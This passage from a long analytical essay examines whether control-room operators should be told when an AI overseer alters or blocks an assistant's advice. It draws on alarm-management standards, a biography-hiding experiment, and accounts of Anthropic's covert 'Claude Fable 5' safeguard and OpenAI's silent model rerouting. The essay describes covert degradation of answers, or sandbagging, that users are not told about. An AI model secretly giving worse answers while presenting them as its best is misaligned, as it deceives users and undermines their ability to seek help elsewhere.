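| **Operator's action** | None | None beyond following the advice | Read a second gauge and shut down if it agrees |
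| **Time available** | Not applicable | Not applicable | About ten minutes |
| **Decision** | Log | Log | Alarm |

Few people would want a notice about a change to the pump's name, but the team still has to define "wording fix" by its effect on what the operator does, not by how little text changes. Replacing "to" with "by" in "reduce the flow to 50" changes one word but gives the operator a different instruction.

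In the second case, the operator will open the valve to 60 per cent whether or not she knows that the assistant first proposed 40. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, asks companies whether any of their alarms exist to make operators do something that should have been automatic. A notice asking her to approve the new setting would be such an alarm. If the new setting creates an extra task, such as checking a temperature ten minutes later, the advice should include that task.

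The answer changes if the operator has already acted on the wrong advice. Suppose the assistant recommended 40 per cent an hour ago and the overseer let the error through, then caught it when the assistant repeated the advice. The valve is now at 40 per cent, and she has to move it before the reactor overheats. This is the same type of alteration as before, so a team that sorts alterations only by type would log it without telling her.

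The blocked shutdown is different because nothing replaces the advice, and whatever prompted the advice may still be happening. If the refinery has a *trip*, a system that shuts the plant down automatically when the operator does nothing, the worst result of silence might be lost production instead of an explosion, and the team might give the alarm a lower priority. But the trip may fail. In Foord's account of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, the high-level alarm on a fuel tank was known to be unreliable, and the trip behind it had slipped into its test position because nobody on site realised that it needed locking. Neither warned the operators that the tank was about to overflow.

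If the refinery relies on the operator to prevent a major accident, the few notices kept after the review need more work than ordinary ones. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes alarms of this kind as "highly managed", which means stricter documentation, training, maintenance and testing. A preset message in place of the blocked answer, like the one Amazon's filter displays, would be far from adequate, because it would show the operator that something had been blocked but not that it was a recommendation to shut down.

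### The Milford Haven explosion

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 did much to make British engineers cautious about alarms. An electrical storm disrupted the plant that morning, and for the next five hours staff faced what the HSE calls a barrage of alarms. One control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain, and the overflow broke a pipe in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The escaping vapour exploded and injured 26 people.

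The HSE's investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read, diagnose and answer alarms at that speed. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that so many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The explosion prompted the regulator to look at alarms more critically and publish guidance on them, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

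Besides the alarms, the HSE blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms would not have opened the valve. The operators had hundreds of messages but lacked the fact they needed most, so the case supports choosing messages carefully more than it supports withholding them.

The HSE also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Suppose an AI assistant had recommended a shutdown, and an overseer had checked that recommendation against the control system's data, which showed the valve as open. The overseer might well have blocked this sound advice, and a policy of silence about blocked advice would have hidden it from the only people who could act on it.

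### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual alarm limits come from Publication 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body. Foord quotes them from the third edition, dated 2013. Each operator should receive fewer than one alarm every five minutes over the long run, and fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset.

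An *alarm flood* is a burst of more alarms than an operator can manage. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the example threshold, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These definitions draw on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and on EEMUA's guide. At Milford Haven the final rate was about 250 alarms in ten minutes, or 125 for each operator if they shared the alarms equally.

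EEMUA also limits alarms by priority, to fewer than ten low-priority and fewer than two medium-priority alarms an hour, and fewer than five high-priority alarms a shift. The first two limits add up to twelve alarms an hour, or one every five minutes. A control room running at its limit can therefore add notices about AI advice only if it removes other alarms.

Suppose a grid operator's assistant makes 60 recommendations an hour and the overseer alters one in twenty. If she were told of every alteration, she would get three notices an hour, a quarter of the allowance. Then a storm brings down a line. The assistant makes 40 recommendations in ten minutes, and the overseer alters one in five because conditions are unusual. She would get eight notices in those ten minutes, which leaves room for one alarm about the grid itself.

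This calculation counts every notice as an alarm, which overstates the burden of a quiet one. An alarm interrupts other work and requires a response. A grey line under a recommendation the operator is already reading does neither, though it still takes a moment to read. EEMUA's limits don't specify how many grey lines are as burdensome as one alarm, so they are a better argument against loud notices than against all notices.

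Many plants miss the targets even without an AI assistant. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them top priority, so operators could not use the priorities to decide which to answer first. EEMUA recommends making only about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, plus about 20 critical alarms. Hospitals have a similar problem with drug alerts, most of which doctors override.

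Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes how the refinery used software from Emerson, an automation company, to bring its alarms closer to EEMUA's guidelines. The 95% figure is the vendor's and measures alarms, not accidents, but it suggests how much of an alarm list can be clutter.

### An adviser that is getting worse

The main objection to this policy is that an alteration that needs no action now may still be a sign that the adviser is failing, as with the grid assistant whose errors multiplied over the summer. A team that reviews alterations one at a time will miss this, because the worksheet has "none" in the action column for each one.

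Control-room engineers reply that the alterations should be logged and the log sent to the people who maintain the assistant. ISA's 2023 guidelines provide for this by defining alerts, prompts and notices for roles other than the operator. A maintenance engineer can compare a month of alterations, find the cause and correct it, while an operator mid-shift can't do much about a language model that has started, for example, reading the wrong column of a table.

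This is a good reply when the decline is slow and somebody reads the log. Foord mentions a power station that tested all its trips once a year. One trip failed two years in a row because nobody had repaired it after the first test.

The reply is much weaker for the operator on shift. Suppose the assistant starts to go wrong at 2 a.m. on Sunday and the engineer opens the log on Monday. Until then, the operator decides how far to rely on the assistant. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) describes how operators use a mental model of their plant to interpret what they see and predict what will happen next. The operator on shift has a mental model that includes an assistant that has been right all night, and a log entry she doesn't read will not correct that model.

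The engineers' definition suggests a partial solution. A single mistake is hardly an "abnormal condition" in an assistant that normally makes one mistake in twenty, but a sudden rise in mistakes is, and the operator can respond promptly by setting the assistant aside and returning to the manual procedure. An alarm on the *rate* of alterations could therefore pass rationalisation even if an alarm on each alteration would not. It might sound when the overseer makes more than eight alterations in an hour and clear when the number falls below four, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around a single threshold. Each site would have to find its own numbers, and an end-of-shift summary might be enough for slower trends.

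Such an alarm counts only the errors the overseer catches. If the assistant starts making mistakes that the overseer's simulation does not model, the advice gets worse but the count does not rise.

### Deciding that no action is needed

A more basic problem with treating alterations like alarms is that rationalisation needs a list people can finish. Foord describes a North Sea oil platform with 2,837 alarms, not counting those for fire and gas, which a patient team could review. An overseer keeps producing alterations that nobody has seen before. The team can set rules for whole classes of alterations, but software then has to classify each new one while the operator waits for her advice.

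In the valve example, it is the overseer that judges 60 per cent to be safe. If it is wrong and the valve should have stayed at 40, the operator needed to reject the change. She won't hear about it, because the overseer's mistake also leads it to conclude that she doesn't need to act. The policy therefore tends to withhold notice of unwarranted alterations, where her own knowledge might help most.

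A deployer could reduce this risk by requiring a notice whenever the altered advice would move a valve by more than ten percentage points, or whenever the overseer blocks a shutdown. This rule does not depend on the overseer's assessment of its own work, because software can measure the difference between two recommendations without determining which is right. The operator would receive more notices, including one for the change from 40 to 60 per cent that the team had assigned to the log.

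## The case for correcting without telling

A deployer could also send no notices and record alterations only in a log. Two unrelated arguments support this policy. One is that people decide better when they see only good advice than when they see bad advice with a warning. The other, which comes from AI companies' efforts to prevent misuse, is that people can test a safeguard for weaknesses if they can see it working.

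### Hiding errors or marking them

A colleague who realises she has a figure wrong will usually correct it before she speaks, and nobody feels deceived at not having heard the wrong one. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested whether AI advice should work the same way. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people should see the doubtful parts of an AI system's answer, marked in some way. But in one study the paper cites, the marks confused participants, who wondered why the system was pointing out its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

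Do and Geyer, of IBM Research, recruited 148 of the company's employees in 22 countries. Each participant played a journalist who was writing about an obscure person using a biography by ChatGPT. The biographies contained 34 separate factual claims on average, and 43 per cent of the claims were wrong. After reading a biography, the participant saw a statement taken from ChatGPT's original claims and judged whether it was correct. A link led to the person's Wikipedia page, which participants could treat as accurate. Everyone did this for four biographies, which gave 592 judgements.

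Each participant saw the biographies in one of five forms. In Do and Geyer's example, the original sentence is "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", and the move to Paris is the doubtful part.

| Display | What the reader saw | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Opened the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No marking** | The original sentence | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
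| **Doubtful text highlighted** | The original, with the doubtful part in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| **Sound text highlighted** | The original, with the sound part in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| **Doubtful text removed** | "He studied architecture [..]" | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| **Doubtful text made vague** | "... before moving to another country in the 1950s" | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

A judgement counts as correct if the participant accepted a true statement or rejected a false one. People who saw the doubtful text in orange did significantly worse than people who read a version with that text removed or made vague. The other differences in that column could be due to chance, including the gap between 78 per cent with no marking and 90 per cent with vague text. The experiment therefore shows that hiding errors worked better than highlighting them, but it does not show that hiding them led to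 better judgements than leaving the biography unchanged.

The result for the orange highlights is surprising because the highlights were accurate. A participant who rejected every orange claim and accepted everything else should have been right nearly every time, and guessing would have given about 50 per cent. The group was right 66 per cent of the time, which suggests that people can have almost perfect information about where the errors are and still use it poorly. Perhaps some participants treated the highlighting as a substitute for checking but didn't trust it enough to follow it. Only 37 per cent opened the source, against 56 to 60 per cent in the other groups, although this difference could also be chance.

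Hiding an error helps in a simpler way. A participant who never read that the man moved to Paris had less reason to believe it when the statement appeared, and an operator can't follow a recommendation she never sees. If the filter instead left the assistant's plan for the neighbouring line on her screen with a warning, she might misread the warning or carry out the plan by mistake.

Do and Geyer measured trust with a questionnaire about the system's competence, goodwill and honesty. The two groups for whom they had hidden errors trusted the system significantly more than the other three groups did. These two groups also correctly rated the biographies as more accurate, and did not find them significantly less complete or coherent.

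It is less clear that this trust was well placed, since it suited the finished biographies but not ChatGPT, which got 43 per cent of its claims wrong. Do and Geyer also asked participants whether they understood when the system's answers might be wrong. The average rating was 3.69 out of 5 when the doubtful text was shown in orange and 2.97 when it was made vague. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction that Norman's argument about silent autopilots would predict. The survey took participants about half an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who work with a silently corrected assistant for months and then lose the overseer.

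### Limits of the biography experiment

Do and Geyer compared correcting errors with marking them. This differs from comparing correction with and without notice, because a deployer can correct the advice and also tell people about the change. The right test would give two groups the same corrected advice and tell only one that it had changed.

One of the five displays came close to doing both. Before the main experiment, Do and Geyer asked six people whether software should remove doubtful text without a trace, replace it with "[text removed due to uncertainty]" or replace it with "[..]". Most chose "[..]", because they wanted few distractions but also wanted to know that something was missing. The 86 per cent score therefore came from people who saw a small notice at every removal. Only the vague text, which had no such mark, resembled silent correction. Its score of 90 per cent was not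 significantly higher, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the marks did harm.

The experiment's "overseer" also made no mistakes. Human annotators had decided which claims were true, and the researchers checked and refined the vague sentences by hand. Do and Geyer acknowledge that real software would sometimes hide correct information, and not telling operators would then conceal the overseer's errors as well as the adviser's.

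The error rate was also unusual, with 43 per cent of the claims wrong. The highlighted biographies must have been full of orange marks, and removing the errors changed a great deal. An assistant that is wrong in one of every twenty recommendations would produce few marks, and an operator might pay more attention to each one. Silent correction would also remove fewer errors.

Participants rated their familiarity with the people in the biographies at 1.05 on a scale where 1 meant none, so they could seldom have spotted a bad correction from memory. A grid operator, however, might know that engineers raised a line's limit this morning. Hiding the original recommendation from her removes information she could use to spot a bad correction.

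Vagueness would also be a bigger problem for the operator than for a journalist, who can write that someone moved abroad in the 1950s. An operator can't carry out an instruction to reduce a power station's output "somewhat". Do and Geyer accept that medical research may need precise details, and suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by hovering over it. They also say that their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions where human oversight is essential, which would seem to exclude the control room.

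The argument for correcting without telling is more convincing for changes like the one in Microsoft's example, where the software corrected a patient's name from Kevin to Jane. The source document shows which name is right, and a nurse reading the summary gains little from learning that it once said Kevin. Replacing one grid manoeuvre with another, however, involves a judgement that the operator may be able to improve on.

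### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The argument about misuse applies when an overseer has to guard against the person reading the answer. Each visible refusal gives someone who wants forbidden help a little information about where the limits are, which a hidden safeguard avoids. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard on a model it was releasing to the public.

The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page *system card*, which reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. Some of the safeguards were visible to users. If automated checks flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model would answer it and the user would see a message about the switch. The same applied to suspected *distillation*, training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

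Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models) differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which gives three examples of such work: building the software that prepares and runs a model's initial training, spreading that training over many computers, and designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective. The company could do this by changing the instructions that reached the model, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or retraining a small part of it. According to the passage, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

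Strictly, this altered the adviser while it was writing, not the finished answer. For the user, the effect was the same as silently altering the answer, because Fable 5 would otherwise have given a different one.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and that most of this traffic would come from fewer than one organisation in a thousand. It gave two reasons for having such a safeguard. First, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and enforcing the ban through software would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. Second, it worried about speeding up companies that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections.

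*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours. Many critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

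Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the safeguard would hold back people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. A notice would have let the affected researchers know that they needed another tool, but it would not have answered either complaint.

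### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic gave way within two days. It announced that, from that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about frontier development, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that users would be able to see every time this happened. According to the system card revised on 11 June (Anthropic, 2026), developers who connect to the model directly are also given a category of reason when a request is refused.

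*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for choosing secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden one more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know what safeguards exist and why.

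Making the safeguard visible risked more false positives, and a company spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more of them while Anthropic refined its checks. According to the revised system card, the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. A safeguard that has to withstand probing needs a wider margin around what it forbids, so it catches more innocent requests.

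Anthropic's original reasoning therefore had some merit. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects ten people and a visible one wrongly affects a hundred. The hidden one makes fewer mistakes, but each does more harm. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, while someone who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend a week building on it. With these invented numbers, innocent users are better off with the hidden safeguard only if an undetected bad answer harms them less than ten times as much as an open switch to an older model.

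Hiding a safeguard also makes it hard to keep checking the claim of "very few false positives". A researcher who gets a poor answer about chip design will probably blame the model or the question. She won't report the safeguard's error if she doesn't know it acted, so the company loses a source of evidence about how often the safeguard is wrong. The estimate of 0.03 per cent measures how much traffic the safeguard would affect, not how much of that traffic would be innocent.

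The worry about probing may still be right, because Anthropic changed course in response to public anger, before anyone could have compared the two designs in use. But the episode shows that a leading AI company was willing to accept more false positives in order to tell people, even some suspected of breaking its rules.

### Promises about the model and about the system

The hidden safeguard was in tension with a promise Anthropic had already made in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should either do its best when it helps with a task or make clear where it is falling short. It should not engage in "deceptively sandbagging", which the document defines as intentionally giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

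The constitution allows some secrecy. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about not helping. The document compares this to conscientious objection. It also says Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the deployer's instructions, so they can look for help elsewhere.

A literal-minded defender of the safeguard could say that it broke no promise, because the constitution describes how Anthropic trains Claude to behave and the safeguard was separate software. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats this gap as the real problem, arguing that commitments about training are worth little if a company can reverse their effect while the model is answering. The user receives a single answer and can't tell whether the model or the software around it made the answer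 worse.

Forethought also worries about other ways companies could use the same techniques. A company could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a particular government. It could target a single political party or even one person, and could start and stop quickly, which would make the interference much harder to detect than a change in training. Governments might also press companies to do this. Forethought does not say that any of this has happened, but the Fable 5 safeguard showed that the techniques are available.

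Forethought suggests that companies could pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions, and could describe the ones they do use somewhere prominent. They could also extend their promises from the model to the whole deployed system, or write a "system spec" that describes how all the parts behave together. Employees would then have grounds to blow the whistle if the company broke these promises, and outside bodies might eventually check whether it kept them.

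The two proposals differ on notices. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, though deep in a long document, so a pledge against undisclosed interventions might have allowed it if the company had announced it prominently, even without notifying the people affected. Applying the constitution to the whole system would have ruled it out, because the system would have been deliberately giving worse answers and passing them off as its best.

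In the control room, the constitution's rule would permit more than Forethought's pledge would. A filter that replaces a dangerous recommendation with a safe one isn't sandbagging, because the grid company is trying to give the operator better advice. The pledge covers any conditional alteration, whether it improves the advice or worsens it, but the company could satisfy the pledge by telling operators in training that the filter exists. Neither the rule nor the pledge would require a notice each time the filter acts, unless the filter removes help without adequately replacing it.

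### OpenAI's rerouting notices

OpenAI moved more gradually from rerouting requests silently to giving notice. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company would route some high-risk requests to a less capable model. A fast program first picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges whether it is dangerous.

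The system card includes results for the slower model on a test set of deliberately hard cases. Human experts placed only 37.1 per cent of the user requests that it flagged, and 24.1 per cent of the AI system's answers that it flagged, in the high-risk or harmful categories. About two-thirds of the flagged requests and three-quarters of the flagged answers were therefore false alarms. The rates in ordinary use may be quite different, because the test set consisted of borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI said that it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

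On 12 February a paying user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. According to the user's post, *Ask HN* (2026), the technical logs showed that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. Programmers who rely on AI advice are operators too, and this one had to investigate to learn which model was giving the advice. The incident shows that an attentive user may soon discover a silent switch, while less attentive users would remain unaware of it. This weakens the case for silence as a defence against skilled attackers.

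OpenAI soon planned to notify users throughout Codex, its programming tool, when checks had rerouted them. A user complaining about false alarms quoted the company's message about this in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Such a notice was appearing in the product by 30 April, according to a guide for developers, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

The later notices give users more control. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6 describes a message that appears while an extra safety check runs. The message warns that the check may take time and offers a faster but less capable model. The user can accept or wait, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". If the system withholds an answer, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. The page also says that a notice does not by itself mean OpenAI thinks the user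 has broken its rules, and explains how to report a mistake.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that software connecting directly to the company's models receives an error code when OpenAI restricts access over suspected misuse. It also says that the checks may catch legitimate security work and that customers can appeal. As with Anthropic's refusals, the deployer decides whether to tell the user.

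Anthropic chose secrecy as part of the safeguard's design and defended it as a way to limit false positives. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced that it would reroute some requests, and it has not publicly presented the missing notices as a defence against probing. But both companies ended up telling users about interventions meant to stop misuse, where the argument for silence should be strongest.

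### Suspected misusers and operators

Unlike a misuse safeguard, which protects other people from the user, the filter in the control room protects the operator's work from a faulty assistant, and she wants it to succeed. She has little reason to probe the filter, since she can already reject the assistant's advice and act on her own judgement. The grid company also knows who is on shift and can read the logs. Concern about probing therefore gives the company almost no reason to hide the filter's alterations from her.

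Companies would find it hard to keep silent with misusers and tell everyone else, because the two groups can send identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to break into it.

The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose the operator suspects that an intruder has broken into a substation's controls. She asks the assistant how someone could open the circuit breakers remotely and how to prevent it. The assistant runs on a commercial model, and the model company's misuse checks flag the question as a possible attack. If a hidden safeguard then weakens the answer, she gets poor advice in an emergency and has no reason to look for better. The grid company can't warn her, because the model company hasn't told it either.

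OpenAI's solution is to give security professionals fuller access if they verify their identity. A grid company could seek a similar arrangement for its control room, along with a written promise that no hidden safeguard will apply there. This would help, but it depends on the model company applying the exemption reliably. The user who found GPT-5.2 in the logs reported that the switching later resumed even though OpenAI had verified their identity.

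A company can also keep the reason for a refusal secret without hiding the refusal, as Claude's constitution allows. If the assistant tells the operator only that it can't fully help with this question, she knows enough to phone the security team. People could still probe such a safeguard, so the company might have to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did. That is probably acceptable in a control room, because an operator who sees a needless refusal only has to make a phone call.

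It may be easier to limit what a silent safeguard can do than to limit whom it affects. OpenAI's monitor also passes possible signs of serious threats to investigators, which a company can do without changing the answer. If a rule allowed silent reporting but not silent changes to answers, a model company could secretly record a suspicious request, but it would have to refuse openly if it thought the answer was too dangerous. If the monitor mistook the operator for an attacker, she would get either the assistant's best advice or a clear sign that she needed to find help elsewhere.

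## A calculation of when notices help operators catch errors

Whether notices help operators catch errors depends partly on how often the overseer is wrong, how often an operator follows up a notice, and how much she checks everything else. The example below uses invented numbers to show which of these factors matter most.

### One shift in the control room

Suppose the grid assistant makes 200 recommendations in a shift and 10 of them are wrong. The safety filter fixes 8 of the 10 and misses 2. It also changes 4 correct recommendations into wrong ones, so the operator receives 6 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

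| | Altered | Unaltered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when it reaches her** | 8 | 186 | 194 |
| **Wrong when it reaches her** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Share wrong** | 33% | 1% | 3% |

When the filter alters a recommendation, it is right twice as often as it is wrong. Even so, an altered recommendation is about 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unaltered one, because nearly all the advice that the filter leaves alone was already correct. Without notices, the operator can't tell the two groups apart and sees 200 recommendations with a 3 per cent error rate.

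Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, use standard names for these proportions. An alarm's *positive predictive value* is the chance that something is wrong when it sounds, and its *negative predictive value* is the chance that nothing is wrong when it doesn't. If the operator treats a notice as a warning about the advice in front of her, the positive predictive value here is 33 per cent and the negative predictive value is 99 per cent.

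### The break-even point

Let *F* be the number of recommendations the overseer spoils and *M* the number of errors it misses. Let *u* be the share of advice the operator checks without notices. With notices, let *r* be the share of marked advice she checks and *v* the share of unmarked advice she checks. Assume for now that a check exposes any error in the advice.

Under silent correction she catches *u*(*F* + *M*) errors on average. With notices she catches *rF* + *vM*. Notices therefore catch more errors when

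*F*(*r* − *u*) > *M*(*u* − *v*).

The left side is the number of extra spoiled recommendations she catches because notices draw her attention to them. The right side is the number of errors in unmarked advice that she would have caught before but now overlooks because she checks that advice less.

Suppose the operator checks 30 per cent of the advice when there are no notices (*u* = 0.30) and 10 per cent of the unmarked advice when there are notices (*v* = 0.10).

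| Policy | Errors caught, out of 6 | Checks made |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent correction** | 1.8 | 60 |
| **Notices, 80% checked** | 3.4 | 28 |
| **Notices, 40% checked** | 1.8 | 24 |
| **Notices, 20% checked** | 1.0 | 21 |

If the operator checks 80 per cent of the notices, she catches nearly twice as many errors as she would without notices, with less than half the checks. She breaks even at 40 per cent (*r* = 0.4), and at 20 per cent she does worse than she would without notices.

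Notices can reduce the number of errors an operator catches, but only if she stops checking other recommendations without making good use of the notices, or if reading them takes time she needed for something else. If she ignored every notice and went on checking 30 per cent of all recommendations, she would still catch 1.8 errors. If she kept making 60 checks but spent 12 of them on the altered recommendations, she would catch about 4.5.

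Some of the drop from *u* to *v* is sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the best strategy for a person working with an alerting system, which is to require less evidence to accept that there is a problem when the system has raised an alert than when it hasn't. An operator who checks unmarked advice less often may simply have noticed that it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

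Notices may also save time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts for as long as checking is worth the effort. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. With the error rates from the grid example, the ideal worker would spend about six minutes on each recommendation if there were no notices. With notices, she would spend 18 minutes on each altered recommendation and about one minute on each of the others. Her total checking time would fall from 21 hours to about seven, and 1.7 errors would get through either way. No operator has 21 hours in a shift, so a real one would probably use the time saved to catch more errors.

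### How the overseer's mistakes change the answer

If the overseer never spoils good advice, *F* is zero and every altered recommendation is right. The only errors left are the two it missed, both in unaltered advice. With the same checking habits, the operator would catch 0.6 errors without notices and 0.2 with them. Do and Geyer's biography experiment had an overseer of this kind, so notices could not have helped its participants catch a bad correction.

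The ratio of missed errors to spoiled advice matters more than the number of either. The break-even point is *r* = *u* + (*M*/*F*)(*u* − *v*). With *u* and *v* as above, *r* exceeds 100 per cent once the overseer misses more than 3.5 errors for each recommendation it spoils. Above that ratio, operators catch fewer errors with notices than without them, even if they check every notice.

Some real systems are past that point. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions and then reconsider. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B, corrected 96 wrong answers, made 40 right answers wrong and left 367 wrong answers uncorrected. About 29 per cent of its changed answers were wrong, close to the invented figure for the grid, but it left nine errors in place for every one it introduced. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers, made 159 wrong and left 227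 uncorrected, which gives a break-even point of 0.59. These models were revising their own work, and a separate filter with its own simulation would probably miss fewer errors. An operator who knew that 12 per cent of Olmo's unchanged answers were wrong would also be unlikely to check only a tenth of them.

The assistant's quality also matters. The next table varies it while keeping the same filter, which fixes 80 per cent of errors and spoils about 2 per cent of correct advice.

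| Errors by the assistant, out of 200 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by the filter** | 1.6 | 8 | 32 |
| **Missed** | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Right advice spoiled** | 4.2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| **Errors reaching the operator** | 4.6 | 6 | 11.4 |
| **Share of altered advice that is wrong** | 72% | 33% | 10% |
| **Break-even *r*** | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The best assistant makes so few errors that most of the filter's alterations are mistakes, and the operator would be better off without the filter. The same arithmetic surprises doctors when they screen for disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. The filter does more harm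 than good once the assistant makes fewer than about five errors in 200, and the grid company should then repair or remove it, whatever it decides about notices.

Notices are harder to justify with the worst assistant, because they mostly mark good corrections while eight missed errors are in the unmarked advice. Norman's argument supports notices in this case, since operators most need to know what the filter is doing when the assistant is failing. Both points can be right, because thirty-five notices in a shift are a poor guide to which recommendation is wrong but strong evidence that something is wrong with the assistant. An operator who drew that conclusion would check the unmarked advice more, which would lower the break-even point.

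A deployer can also adjust how readily the overseer steps in, and the best setting depends on what the operator does. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this with a mathematical model of an automatic monitor that alerts a human one. The pair does not perform best at the setting where the automatic monitor performs best alone, which is the setting designers usually choose.

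Suppose the grid company makes its filter stricter, so that it misses only one error but spoils seven good recommendations. The operator now receives eight wrong recommendations instead of six. Under silent correction, more errors get past her (5.6, up from 4.2), but if she has notices and checks 80 per cent of them, fewer do (2.3, down from 2.6). The stricter filter also sends 16 notices a shift instead of 12. If the extra notices tire her so that she checks only 70 per cent, 3.0 errors get past her, which is more than the 2.6 with the original filter. Sorkin and Woods likewise advised designers to take the operator's workload into account when choosing the setting.

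### What people disagree about

The control-room engineers' worry about alarm fatigue concerns *r*. They expect an operator who has read many notices that needed no action to stop following them up. That would be somewhat understandable in this example, where two notices in three mark a good correction. Whether *r* would fall below 40 per cent is an empirical question.

The variable *v* reflects a different worry, that an operator will take the absence of a notice as the overseer's approval. If she kept checking 30 per cent of the unmarked advice, notices would help at any *r* above 0.3. If she stopped checking it altogether, they would help only at an *r* above 0.45. In this example *v* matters less than *r*, though it would matter much more with an overseer that missed many errors.

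Both invented values are plausible. Manzey and colleagues had students run a simulated chemical plant with an unreliable quality alarm, which they could check against perfect data in about eight seconds. When only 30 per cent of the alarms were right, the students still checked most of them. Students in a group whose "all clear" signals were right 98 per cent of the time almost never checked those signals. The sessions were too short to show what happens after months of notices.

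*u* is not a fixed habit either. According to Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document, than in other conversations. The difference is small and may reflect the kind of task, but silently corrected advice also looks finished. If *u* is actually 0.1 in a busy control room, the operator catches only 0.6 errors without notices, and notices help if she checks more than a tenth of them.

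The calculation assumes that a check always exposes an error, but whether operators can judge the overseer's work is disputed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether evidence of an error is available in time from whether the person can recognise it. Lijo gives the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes as 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time to find one. If *κ* is five minutes, a two-minute check finds an error a third of the time. When all checks are equally unreliable, the break-even point stays the same, but the gain from notices shrinks. The operator would catch 1.1 errors with notices and 0.6 without.

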